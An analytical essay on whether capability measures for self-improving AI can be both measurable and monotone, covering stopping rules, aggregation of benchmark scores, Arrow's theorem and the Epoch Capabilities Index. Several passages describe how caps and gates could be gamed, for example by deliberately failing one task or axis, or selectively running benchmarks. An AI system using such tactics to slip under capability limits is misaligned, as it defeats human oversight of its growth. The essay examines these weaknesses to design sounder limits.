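# Capability measures for bounding self-improving AI systems: can one be both measurable and monotone?

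## What must a capability measure do before it can limit a self-improving system?

A self-improving AI system produces output that changes it or builds its successor. That output may be a rewritten prompt, a new software tool, a batch of training data, or the code that trains the next model. I. J. Good wrote in 1966 of an "intelligence explosion" that might follow once machines could design more capable machines. The idea remained mostly theoretical for decades, but *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) now surveys examples from software engineering, web navigation, scientific research and robotics. People who want to keep such a process within limits, whether by mathematical proof or by a rule that binds developers, need a quantity to limit, which is usually called capability.

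A self-improving system passes through successive versions, $A_0, A_1, A_2$ and so on. Ren and colleagues treat each version as a model with its trained parameters plus a scaffold, the software around the model (prompts, memory, tools, control logic) that lets it act as an agent. An iteration turns $A_n$ into $A_{n+1}$ by making a lasting change to either part. Notes that the model discards after a job do not make a new version. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) single out the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies the changes, and which may itself change.

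A capability measure is a rule $m$ that assigns each version $A$ of a system a number $m(A)$, meant to express how much that version can do. Ren and colleagues use the expected score on a set of tasks outside the improvement process.

### What a bound is for

Under a stopping rule, developers halt when $m$ reaches some value $c$. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed a rule of this kind in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, based partly on how well a raw model predicts text, and Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. A growth limit caps the rise in $m$ per iteration at some amount $d$, which gives developers more time. If the system starts at 0.60 and $d$ is 0.05, it needs at least four iterations to reach 0.80. A third option is to try to prove that growth levels off by itself, which would make an outside limit unnecessary.

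The opposite of levelling off is runaway growth, and Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, try to say when it can happen. They treat capability as a quantity $I$ that changes over time and ask whether it reaches infinity at a finite date. If the rate of growth is at least $aI^p$, with $a$ positive and the exponent $p$ above 1, it does so no later than

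$$T = \frac{I(0)^{1-p}}{a(p-1)}.$$

With $I(0)=1$, $a=0.1$ and $p=2$, that date is $t=10$. If $p$ is at most 1 and $a$ stays bounded, the explosion never happens. The paper uses conditions like these to derive controls such as power caps, evaluation gates and automatic shutdown at a threshold. The mathematics of such inequalities is well understood, but it is much less clear what to use for $I$, and the paper lists the choice of capability metric among its limitations.

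### Two meanings of "monotone"

Bounds of this sort call for a measure that is monotone, a word with two meanings here.

A measure is order-preserving if, whenever system B does at least as well as system A on every task, B's number is at least A's. Jafari and colleagues make this an axiom. It is a property of the measure alone, so anyone can check it on paper before any system exists. The mean and the minimum of the task scores are both order-preserving. When each system is better at some tasks, such as B at mathematics and A at chemistry, an order-preserving measure may rank the two either way.

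A measure is non-decreasing over iterations if $m(A_{n+1}) \ge m(A_n)$ for every $n$. Whether this holds depends on how the system changes as well as on the measure, so the measure's formula alone is not enough to determine it.

If no version of the system does worse than its predecessor on any task, then every order-preserving measure is non-decreasing from version to version. If a version does worse on even one task, at least one order-preserving measure falls, because the score on that task alone is such a measure. Guaranteeing that no order-preserving measure ever falls is therefore the same as guaranteeing that the system never gets worse at any task.

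Real systems do get worse at some tasks. Ren and colleagues write that self-improvement "naturally exhibits plateaus or regressions", and advise evaluators to track how often a system fails tasks it used to solve. Liu and colleagues warn that changes over many iterations may degrade capabilities and make components interfere with one another. A developer can try to prevent this by accepting only changes that pass a test, as in the Two-Gate rule from *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025). Without such a rule, the developer is assuming that the system's capability will not decrease.

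### Three versions on three tasks

Suppose three successive versions get the following scores, where 1 is perfect. The last column averages the best scores any version has reached so far on each task.

| Version | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean of best so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.683 |
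| 3 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.667 | 0.40 | 0.717 |

The mean rises at each step. The minimum rises and then drops because version 3 lost 0.15 on task 2. Both measures are order-preserving, but they can disagree here. No version does at least as well as its predecessor on all three tasks, so order-preservation doesn't constrain the ranking.

The rising mean also hides a regression. Between versions 2 and 3, the system gained 0.05 on one task and 0.15 on another but lost 0.15 on the third. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a record of regressions distinguishes accumulated capability from displaced capability.

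Suppose a stopping rule applies when the minimum reaches $c = 0.55$. Version 2 triggers it. A tester who scores every version and halts the project permanently at the first crossing doesn't need a monotone measure. But tests cost money, and a tester who skipped version 2 would score version 3 at 0.40 and pass it, although it beats version 2 on two tasks out of three. Version 3 would also pass if the rule let work resume once the score fell back below $c$. A lapse in one skill would then be enough to lift the halt, and a developer in a hurry could cause that lapse deliberately. With a non-decreasing measure, neither failure can occur, because a score below $c$ shows that every earlier version was below $c$ too.

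The last column of the table uses a running maximum, which cannot fall whatever the system does. But the resulting number may not describe anything that exists. The best single version averages only 0.667, not 0.717. To reach 0.717, the developer would have to keep version 2 for every instance of task 2, use version 3 for the rest, and have some way of telling the tasks apart. Whether 0.717 is the right number therefore depends on what counts as "the system". If the developer still has the old versions and can easily write a router, 0.717 is a fair estimate of what the developer has available. If someone has deleted the old versions, it is too high, though overestimating capability is safer than underestimating it when the purpose is to set a limit.

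### Ceilings and scales

If a measure never decreases and has a ceiling, its values converge, by a standard theorem of analysis. The total of all future rises cannot exceed the gap between the present value and the ceiling. A system at 0.60 on a scale that ends at 1 therefore has at most eight more iterations with a rise of 0.05 or more. If the measure could decrease, it might swing up and down forever, even with upper and lower bounds. The theorem does not tell us when the rises will happen, however. The system might stay at 0.60 for a thousand iterations and jump to 0.95 on the next.

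It also gives no idea how much ability the ceiling stands for. Any percentage score stops at 100, so any non-decreasing percentage converges, and this holds for a system on the verge of an intelligence explosion as much as for a spell-checker. Jafari and colleagues run into the problem when they fix the units of $I$. For each task in a benchmark family they take the logarithm of the system's loss (its error) relative to an irreducible floor. They average these logarithms, reverse the sign, and shift the result so that it equals zero at a reference date. If the floors are genuine, no loss ever drops below its floor, and the number can never exceed the average log gap at the reference date. An infinite value is therefore impossible by definition, before anyone has said a word about power caps. (Their notion of a singularity has a second clause, infinite speed at a finite level, which the definition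 does not exclude.)

A ceiling is more convincing when it is derived from how the system works. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) models a coding system as frozen weights plus a changeable scaffold, and argues for tracking the set of edits the system can reach. It offers a theorem that repeated refinement produces monotone improvement, bounded by a ceiling that also applies when more agents are added. The proof checker Lean verified the algebra but, as the paper acknowledges, could not verify the modelling assumptions that connect the theorem to any actual system.

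Growth limits and levelling-off proofs require more than monotonicity in either sense, because they depend on the distances between scores as well as their order. Lewis (2026), in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y...*, argues that benchmark scores roughly preserve order but that a small increase in score could mean a very large increase in capability, or the reverse. Suppose a system's failure rate halves every round, from 0.10 to 0.05 to 0.025. Its success rate rises by 0.05, then by 0.025, and levels off at 1. If capability is instead measured by the number of halvings, the same system gains 1 per round without end. Both measures rank every version identically, but growth levels off only when measured by success rate.

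Whether growth counts as runaway depends just as much on the scale. In the earlier example, suppose growth equals $0.1I^2$ exactly, so that $I = 10/(10-t)$ and goes to infinity at $t=10$. The quantity $1 - 1/I$ puts all versions in the same order, but it equals $t/10$, which rises steadily from 0 to 1. The change of scale has reduced the exponent $p$ from 2 to 0. Jafari and colleagues state that estimates of $p$ are unaffected by any strictly monotone rescaling of the individual losses. That is too strong, because with a single task such a rescaling can stretch or compress $I$ in just this way. They are right about the weaker claim that multiplying $I$ by a positive constant, or adding a constant, does not change whether it goes to infinity in finite time.

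### Measurable, monotone and useless

A measure is measurable in the practical sense if a finite procedure that testers have the resources to run can estimate it with a known error. Mathematicians also use the word for a function regular enough for integrals and probabilities to be well defined, and Jafari and colleagues use it in both senses. The technical sense does not help testers, because nearly any function one can write down satisfies it.

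One practical requirement is to fix the test conditions. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* writes performance as $P(s, b, \mathcal{D}, E)$, the expected score of an agent in state $s$ with budget $b$ on tasks from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, with external support $E$ such as access to a teacher. If the tester raises the budget between versions, the score may change even if the agent has not.

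The measure's error must also be known. If each task in the table consists of 100 pass-or-fail questions, and the tester draws new ones for each version, the mean's rise from 0.65 to 0.667 has a standard error of about 0.037. That is more than twice the rise, so the tester couldn't tell whether the true mean had risen or fallen. The tester would need roughly 1,900 questions per task to put the rise two standard errors above zero. Noise also makes the best-so-far column drift upwards, because the column records the maximum of the scores. If a tester scores an unchanged system ten times on a task, with independent errors of 0.03, the best of the ten scores will be about 0.046 too high on average.

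It is easy to find a measure that is both measurable and monotone. The constant $m(A) = 7$ is an example. Testers can estimate it without effort or error, it is order-preserving, and it never falls. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026), which studies automated gates that accept or reject changes to a system, notes that for a constant score the gate that rejects everything makes no errors, because it never accepts a non-improvement and there are no improvements for it to miss. An iteration counter, $m(A_n) = n$, is equally easy to measure and rises every round, as does the system's cumulative electricity bill. The counter is not order-preserving, though, since it ranks version 6 above version 5 even if version 6 is worse at everything. A rule to halt at $n = 10$ limits the number of iterations but not how much each one changes the system, because one may reword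 a prompt and the next may introduce a whole new model.

Such measures have no dependable connection with the abilities that people want to limit. A measure is informative if it changes when those abilities change. The requirement to be informative makes the problem hard, and a measure must meet it while also being measurable and monotone. Any proposed measure therefore raises three questions. What finite procedure estimates it, and with what error? In what sense is it monotone, and does this follow from the formula or from an assumption about how the system will change? Would the measure increase if the abilities of concern grew?

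The answer to that last question depends on which abilities are of concern. For self-improvement, an obvious one is skill at making further improvements, and Liu and colleagues point out that a system can get better at its tasks without gaining this skill. A task average might therefore rise for many rounds while the ability that would drive a feared explosion stayed the same, and presumably the reverse could also happen. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* suggests judging an improver by the performance of its descendants, with every improver under comparison given the same starting states and improvement budget. That design is sensible, but it requires running the improvement process to find out whether the process is safe.

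A measure can also track the right tasks and still rise as capability falls. Moser and colleagues construct a case with a time limit, illustrated here with six tasks. The starting program solves all six but takes slightly too long on each, so its timed score is 0 and its true score is 6. Its successor solves the first task at once, stays slow but correct on the next four, and gets the sixth wrong, so its timed score is 1 and its true score is 5. Two more changes of the same kind bring both scores to 3. The timed score is computable, and a gate that accepts only programs with a higher timed score accepts all three changes, even though they halve the number of tasks the program can solve. The starting program is the most worrying one for someone who wants to set a limit, because it can solve every task but has a timed score of 0.

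This chain of programs is artificial and doesn't show how often real systems drift like this. The drift requires only correct behaviour that takes longer than the tester is willing to wait, without deception or any attempt to game the test. Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the quick test for each round and occasionally repeating it with a longer time limit, which would detect the slow successes. They leave open how fast the drift can grow when the system adapts to the schedule of those longer tests.

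## Can scores on many tasks be combined into one number?

In the three-task table above, no version did at least as well as another on every task. In order theory, system B dominates system A if B scores at least as high on every task and higher on at least one. If each scores higher on some task, they are incomparable. More pairs become incomparable as tasks are added. If the rankings on different tasks were independent, one of two systems would dominate the other with probability 1/2 on two tasks and about 1/500 on ten. Real tasks correlate, so domination is more common than that, but a large test suite will usually include a task that the weaker system does better.

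Combining scores into one number ranks every pair of systems, including pairs in which each system does better on some task. Suppose A scores 0.9 and 0.1 on two tasks, and B scores 0.45 on both. A is ahead on the arithmetic mean, 0.50 to 0.45, but B is ahead on the geometric mean (the square root of the product), 0.45 to 0.30. Both means are order-preserving, meaning that they never rank a system below one it matches or beats on every task, so that requirement doesn't decide between them. The choice of weights can also change the ranking. In a weighted arithmetic mean, A leads only if task 1 carries more than 43.75% of the weight.

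If only the ranking counts, the choice of formula matters less for real models than the example suggests. *ATLAS* (2026), a test of how well models handle long inputs, ranks 26 models by the harmonic mean of three category scores. Switching to the arithmetic or geometric mean moved no model by more than three places. Using the minimum changed the ranking somewhat more, because it depends only on each model's weakest category.

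A stopping rule depends on the level of the score, though, and levels change much more than rankings when the averaging formula changes. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026) compares ways of prompting models on moral questions. One prompting strategy scored 0.224 under the harmonic mean and 0.392 under the arithmetic mean, while the ranking of strategies hardly changed. A cap of 0.3 would stop it under the arithmetic mean but not under the harmonic mean. Also, nobody had selected the models and prompts in these comparisons for their score under a particular formula. A self-improvement process that keeps whatever raises one average might well produce increasingly uneven scores across tasks, and the averages disagree most when scores are uneven.

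### When one number is enough

The relation "does at least as well on every task" is a preorder, meaning that every system does at least as well as itself, and that if C does at least as well as B, and B as A, then C does at least as well as A. *Representing preorders with injective monotones* (Hack, Braun and Gottwald, 2021) classifies numerical functions on a preorder by how much of the preorder they capture. A monotone is what this reference calls an order-preserving measure. A strict monotone also gives a higher score to any system that dominates another. The arithmetic mean is a strict monotone, but the minimum is not, because it doesn't change when a system improves only on tasks other than its weakest. A utility function represents the preorder exactly, so $f(A) \le f(B)$ if and only if B does at least as well as A on every task.

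A utility function can exist only if the preorder has no incomparable pairs, since any two real numbers are comparable. A single number can therefore capture "at least as good at everything" only when no system beats another on one task and loses to it on a different task. Having no incomparable pairs is also sufficient for a finite or countable collection of systems, but not for a continuum. For example, ranking by task 1 and using task 2 only to break ties makes every pair comparable, but no real-valued function represents that ranking if both scores vary continuously.

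Two scores can be combined into one number without losing either. If the scores are whole percentages, we can multiply the first by 1,000 and add the second, so A (90 and 10) becomes 90,010 and B (45 and 45) becomes 45,045. The combined number is order-preserving, but a cap on it is in effect a cap on task 1, because no gain on task 2 can outweigh a single point on task 1.

A set of functions can represent an ordering that no single function can. Hack and colleagues define a multi-utility as a set of functions such that B does at least as well as A exactly when every function in the set scores B at least as high as A. Their running example is uncertainty. One probability distribution is more uncertain than another if moving probability from likelier to less likely outcomes turns the second into the first. The distributions (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) are incomparable in this sense.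 Shannon entropy, the usual measure, rates the first as slightly more uncertain (0.950 to 0.943), while Rényi entropy of order 2, another standard measure, rates the second as more uncertain (0.868 to 0.821). Two numbers are enough to make the comparison correctly, the largest probability and the sum of the two largest, with lower values meaning more uncertainty. The first distribution has 0.6 and 0.8 and the second has 0.5 and 0.9, so neither is more uncertain by both measures.

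Physicists meet the same problem in resource theories, which study what can be made from what using a given set of free operations. Coecke, Fritz and Spekkens (2014), in *A mathematical theory of resources*, write $a \succeq b$ if resource $a$ can be converted into resource $b$, and prove that a complete family of monotones always exists. To construct one, let $M_i(a) = 1$ if $a \succeq i$ and 0 otherwise, for each resource $i$. If $a$ cannot be converted into $b$, then $M_b(a) = 0$ but $M_b(b) = 1$, so $M_b$ rules out the conversion. Applied to AI, this would mean keeping a collection of reference systems and checking, for each one, whether the new version matches it on every task.

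As Coecke and colleagues point out, it is therefore easy to show that a complete family exists, and the interesting question is whether a small one does. For $n$ tasks, the $n$ scores form a complete family, and no smaller family is complete if the scores can vary freely. A smaller family has to rely on regularities in how the scores move together, which can only be established empirically.

### A cap on every score

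With a family of measures, each task has its own cap, instead of one cap on a total, and the developer halts when any score reaches its cap. With caps of 0.6 on both tasks, A breaches the limit and B does not. A lower score on one task cannot offset a higher score on another, so a system cannot stay under the limit by getting worse at poetry while it gets better at breaking into computers.

Separate caps also work better for teams. In a toy example from Coecke and colleagues' paper, a group's proficiency in each of two subjects, arithmetic and biology, is that of its best member. Suppose one system scores 0.9 in arithmetic and 0.1 in biology, and another scores the reverse. Each averages 0.5, so both would meet a cap of 0.6 on the average score, but a team that sends every task to the better member averages 0.9, far over the cap. With a separate cap on each task, if both members are below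 every cap, the team is too, provided it does no better on any task than its best member. A real team may do better, for instance if its members check each other's work, so a tester would still have to score the team.

Setting a separate cap on each task creates many chances for error. If each of 57 tasks has an independent 5% chance of a wrongly reported breach, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 95%. Testers can demand stronger evidence on each task, but then they must ask more questions or miss more real breaches.

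A developer can turn the caps back into one number by dividing each score by its cap and taking the largest result, then halting when that number reaches 1. This measure is order-preserving, though not strictly, and it gives the same verdict as the separate caps. The caps now determine how much each task counts, as the weights did before. But people can argue about a cap one task at a time, by asking how much skill at that task is too much, and it is hard to say what a comparable argument about a weight would be.

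### Tasks as voters

Many leaderboards avoid adding up scores and combine rankings instead. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) treat such a leaderboard as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. This brings in a theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Suppose there are at least three candidates and a finite number of voters, at least two, and each voter supplies only a ranking. Then no rule can turn every possible collection of rankings into one overall ranking, without cycles or gaps, and also satisfy all of these conditions:

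- If every voter ranks B above A, the overall ranking does too.
- No single voter's strict preferences always prevail.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders A and B (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

Zhang and Hardt state their version for three or more tasks, but two are enough.

In practice, the last condition is usually the one that fails. A common rule is the mean win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins. In Zhang and Hardt's example, three models compete on nine tasks. Four tasks rank them 1, 2, 3; three rank them 2, 3, 1; and two rank them 3, 1, 2. Models 1 and 2 tie with ten wins each. Adding a fourth model that is worse than model 2 on all nine tasks gives model 2 nine more wins and model 1 only six. Model 2 then leads 19 to 16 (the paper prints 17, an error that does not affect the result), although neither model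 has changed.

A win rate cannot be used to set a limit if the opponents can change. It can fall while a system improves, if the other systems improve faster, and a developer could shift it by entering or withdrawing other models. Fixing the set of opponents permanently removes the problem, because a version's win rate then depends only on its own scores.

Pairwise majority voting satisfies the independence condition but can produce cycles, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Worse, it can let a self-improving system decline on every task. Suppose a gate accepts any change that improves most tasks, and a system starts with scores of (0.60, 0.60, 0.60). The gate accepts (0.61, 0.61, 0.30), then (0.62, 0.40, 0.31), then (0.30, 0.41, 0.32). Each version beats its predecessor on two of the three tasks, but the last is far below the starting point on all three.

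Arrow's theorem assumes that only rankings count. The arithmetic mean avoids the theorem's conclusion by using the sizes of the scores. It has no dictator, it respects unanimity, and its ranking of two systems depends only on their scores. But it assumes that a point on one task is worth a fixed number of points on another. Zhang and Hardt doubt this, because progress is easier on some tasks than on others and an average then favors progress on the easier ones. The two means in the opening example give conflicting results because they value gains differently. Ranking systems by geometric mean is equivalent to ranking them by the arithmetic mean of the logarithms of their scores, so a gain from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as one from 0.45 to 0.90, whereas under the arithmetic mean it counts only as much as one from 0.45 to 0.55.

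Even with an average of scores, the ranking of two systems can depend on which other systems are tested if the tester rescales scores relative to that group. When each score is divided by the best score on that task, B leads A by 0.75 to 0.61. If a system that scores 0.2 and 0.9 is added, A leads B by 0.56 to 0.50. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) notes that adding a model can cause such reversals through normalisation or reweighting.

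### How much depends on the weights

Zhang and Hardt then measured how fragile existing leaderboards were. They scored each benchmark for diversity, from 0 if all tasks rank the models alike to 1 if the rankings look random, and searched for the seemingly harmless change that would alter the overall ranking most. For seven benchmarks that average scores, they replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which preserves the order of models on that task but shrinks the gaps between their scores. For eleven that combine rankings, they added models from the bottom 80% and checked how the ranking of the top 20% changed.

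In the first group, diversity had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of model pairs that changed places. SuperGLUE, a fairly uniform set of language tasks, had a diversity of 0.13, and the search reversed 12% of its pairs. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which mixed mathematics, science and common sense, had a diversity of 0.82. The search reversed 54% of its pairs and moved one model about 85 places out of a possible 99. In the second group, the correlation was weaker, at 0.61.

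Zhang and Hardt present this as a trade-off between diversity and stability. Part of the trade-off follows from the definitions. Random answers add the same expected amount to every model's score, so the change amounts to cutting the task's weight, and the search could cut it by a factor of 100 or more. Changing the weights can reverse a pair only if neither model dominates the other, and diversity roughly measures how many such pairs there are. "Irrelevant" also understates the effect of a change that nearly removes a task. A more informative result comes from a milder test in which every task kept at least half its correct answers, so that weights differed by at most a factor of two. Even then, 13% of pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard reversed.

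Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, studied when these problems arise. They used results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and treated metrics such as accuracy, speed and output length as voters. They found majority cycles in 51 subjects. In 44, adding one model reversed the order of two others under a rule that averages ranks. But when all three voters were versions of accuracy, the majority ranking was free of cycles in every case they tried. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, it was free of cycles in about 81% of cases. Arrow's theorem covers every possible pattern of votes, but metrics that measure nearly the same thing produce only patterns without cycles.

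A single capability score is useful to the extent that different abilities rise together, and people disagree about how much they do. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini find that model rankings vary substantially between subjects even within MMLU.

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) measures resistance to cheating by calculating how many datasets a developer would have to train on to bring a given model to the top of the ranking. On a suite of 24 hard reasoning tasks, the median was 13 under the arithmetic mean and 22 under the mean win rate. The mean win rate resists this kind of gaming best, but it is useless for a fixed limit unless the set of models being compared is fixed too. The calculation also assumes that the developer wants a high score, whereas a developer facing a cap wants a low one, and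 under some formulas failing a single task is enough to get it.

### A weighted geometric mean of ten abilities

An index built for self-improving systems shows what happens then. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, proposes ten axes, including planning, memory, tool use, coordination and "self-revision", each scored from 0 to 1. With $w_x$ as the weight of axis $x$ and $W$ as the sum of the weights, the index is

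$$C = \Big(\prod_x x^{w_x}\Big)^{1/W}.$$

Eight axes have weight 1, self-revision has 1.5 and physical embodiment has 0.5. These are Chojecki's defaults. No data or derivation supports them, and the paper tests no real systems. For software agents, Chojecki removes embodiment and says that its 0.5 is shared equally among planning, memory and tool use, but the listed weights rise by 0.25 each, or 0.75 in all. The error makes little difference to the scores, but it would be harder to make if something outside the paper determined the weights.

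The index never falls when a score on one of its ten axes rises, and a zero on any axis makes the whole index zero. Chojecki wants a zero to have this effect because the scale is meant to certify broad ability, and a lopsided system should not pass. But the rule makes the index unsuitable for setting a limit, because a highly capable system can score 0. For example, a system that scores 0.9 on nine axes but has never revised itself gets an index of 0. If its self-revision score rises to 0.01, the index jumps to 0.46. A developer could also keep the index at 0 by making the system fail on one axis.

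The self-revision axis causes a further problem because it adds up the gains from changes the system made to itself within a reporting window. If the system makes no successful change in the next window, the axis returns to 0, and so does the index. The index can therefore fall from one period to the next even though the system is as capable as before.

An optional correction for "jaggedness" also breaks order-preservation. It multiplies the index by the square root of the ratio of the lowest axis score to the median. With three equally weighted axes at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the corrected index is 0.283. If only the middle score rises, to 0.6, the index drops to 0.275, because the higher median makes the penalty grow faster than the mean.

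Chojecki's *Psychometric Tests for AI Agents and Their Moduli Space* (2025) is more general, replacing the fixed formula with a class of "capability functionals" that turn an agent's results on a battery of tests into a number, subject to axioms. The monotonicity axiom, that better results must not lower the number, deliberately applies only when the spread between families of tasks does not grow and costs do not rise. The paper's worked formula is a weighted average minus $\lambda$ times the variance between families, minus a penalty for cost. The paper does not fix $\lambda$, but with $\lambda = 6$ and two equally weighted families at 0.5, raising one family to 0.9 lowers the score from 0.50 to 0.46. The cost penalty is also odd in a safety measure, since a system that can do something dangerous at great expense can still do it.

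Chojecki's framework places all possible batteries in one space and assumes that an agent's score changes gradually between neighbouring batteries. If the score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and every battery lies within $\delta$ of a tested one, then the agent's score on any untested battery is within $L\delta$ of its score on the nearest tested one. This would be very useful for setting a limit, but nobody has estimated $L$ for a real agent. The distance between two batteries also depends partly on how scores are distributed on them, so it is hard to know how far a battery that no one has run is from the tested ones.

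Chojecki's *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) makes the list of family scores primary and a single total optional, which is closer to the family of measures described above. Each family score is the agent's worst result over the batteries in that family. The worst result is a cautious measure for certifying competence, but the best result would be better for capping dangerous ability, because a system is dangerous if it can carry out an attack under even one set of conditions.

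### When the set of tasks changes

A limit meant to last for years will need new tasks, because many of its original ones will stop being useful. If one system dominates another, adding a task can make the two incomparable, but it cannot make incomparable systems comparable. As the suite grows, comparing systems therefore depends more and more on the formula that combines their scores. The formula also determines how much a new task can change one system's combined score. With $n$ equally weighted tasks scored from 0 to 1, one more task moves the arithmetic mean by at most $1/(n+1)$, or less than 0.02 for a suite of 57. A worst-case score such as Chojecki's can only fall or stay the same, so a developer could bring it under a cap by adding a hard test. A geometric mean drops to zero if the system scores zero on the new task.

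Even with equal weights, the combined score depends on whether the weights apply to individual metrics or to groups of metrics. *FinTrace* (2026), which grades models on long financial tasks, averages nine metrics, six of which are judged by a language model. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 0.788 when each metric counts equally, but 0.826 when the six judged metrics make up half of the total and the other three make up the other half. Similarly, when tasks are weighted equally, splitting one task into two has the same effect as doubling its weight.

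As a task saturates, it affects the ranking less, even if its assigned weight stays the same. Once the best systems all score about 0.99 on it, it adds nearly the same amount to each of their averages, so their order depends mostly on the other tasks. *ProMoral-Bench* halved the weight of a nearly saturated task and found almost the same ranking. Removing such a task can still change whether a system stays under a cap, because it changes the average. A system that scores 0.99, 0.50 and 0.50 averages 0.66, which breaches a cap of 0.6, but it averages 0.50 and passes if the saturated task is removed.

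Chojecki's ten-axis index has a similar weakness in its anchors, the raw results that count as 0 and 1 on each axis. The upper anchor may be the performance of a team of experts, and any progress beyond it leaves the axis at 1. The lower anchor may be a well-tuned language model working alone, and a system that does no better than that on even one axis scores zero overall. The paper fixes both anchors only for a "leaderboard period", and moving them can change the order of systems as well as their scores. Suppose one system has raw scores of 60 and 80 on two equally weighted axes that run from 0 to 100, and another has 80 and 55. The first system has the higher geometric mean. If the lower anchor on the first axis rises to 50, the first system's 60 becomes 0.2 and the second's 80 becomes 0.6, which puts the second system ahead.

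To keep old and new numbers comparable, a tester can freeze the suite, which lets it saturate, or keep every old version of the AI system runnable and rescore it whenever the suite changes. A tester can also estimate a common scale from systems that took overlapping sets of tests, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. Separate caps reduce this problem, because adding a task adds a cap without changing the others. Dropping a task still removes a constraint, so a tester should have a harder replacement ready before retiring a saturated test of a dangerous skill.

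## What do indices fitted to benchmark results measure?

Testers rarely have scores for every model on every benchmark. Many old models are out of use by the time a new benchmark appears, and there is little point in giving a new model a test it would ace. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, works around these gaps with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from 41 benchmarks into a single score for each model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind it. The paper's dataset has 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

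The method is a form of item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Each student has an unknown ability, each question has an unknown difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between the two. ECI treats an entire benchmark as one question and a model's score on it as the chance of success. For model $m$ and benchmark $b$,

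$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. The logistic curve $\sigma$ is S-shaped and runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

Suppose the slope is 1. A model that scores 88% is 2 units above the benchmark, because $\sigma(2)\approx 0.88$, and a model that scores 27% is 1 unit below it, because $\sigma(-1)\approx 0.27$. The two models are therefore 3 units apart.

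A benchmark's slope determines how fast scores change with capability. In Epoch AI's example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that goes from 140 to 150 on the index should rise from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

### Comparing models that never took the same test

Suppose benchmark X has difficulty 0, both benchmarks have slope 1, and one model took both.

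| Model | Score on X | Score on Y | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 27% | not tested | −1 |
| Middle | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| New | not tested | 88% | 5 |

The middle model's score on X puts it at 2. The middle model is 1 unit below Y, so Y has difficulty 3. The new model is 2 units above Y, which puts it at 5. That is 6 units above the old model, although the old and new models have no test in common.

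The answer depends on Y's slope. If that slope is 2, the same scores give Y a difficulty of 2.5 and the new model a capability of only 3.5. A second shared model can show which slope is right. If it scores 95% on X, its capability is 3, and it should score 50% on Y if Y's slope is 1 but 73% if the slope is 2.

Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, rather than link by link, using least squares to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian version, which produces a range of plausible values for each quantity instead of a single best fit.

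### Is ECI measurable, monotone and informative?

ECI is quite measurable. Fitting it takes little computation once the benchmark results exist, and the Bayesian version gives a 90% interval for each model. But the errors are large compared with the differences between leading models. In a table from Epoch AI whose newest models date from December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0 (interval 151.5 to 158.4) and GPT-5.2 scores 152.0 (149.0 to 157.0). A tester enforcing a cap of 155 could not be sure that either model was under it.

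Epoch AI includes a model in the ECI only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. A system that scored above 90% on every benchmark would therefore get no ECI until someone supplied harder benchmarks, although a limit should presumably cover such a system.

ECI is order-preserving if testers fix the difficulties and slopes and give every version the same benchmarks, because a higher score on one benchmark can then never lower the fitted capability. Neither condition holds in ordinary use. In the example above, suppose X has difficulty 0 and Y has difficulty 3. Model A scores 88% on X and skips Y, where it would have scored 10%. Model B scores 88% on X and 12% on Y. B does at least as well as A on both benchmarks, but least squares gives A a capability of 2 and B a capability of 1.5. Requiring several benchmarks per model makes such reversals smaller but doesn't rule them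 out, so a developer under a cap would have a reason to be selective about which benchmarks it runs.

Refitting is a separate problem because, as Epoch AI warns, a model's value may shift slightly when new results come in, even if nobody has retested that model. Ho and colleagues put o3-mini slightly above o1, and o1 slightly above Claude Opus 4. Epoch's later table reverses the order, with Opus 4 at 143.1, o1 at 142.3 and o3-mini at 141.0. These differences are well within the error, but they would have determined which models exceeded a legal cap of 142.

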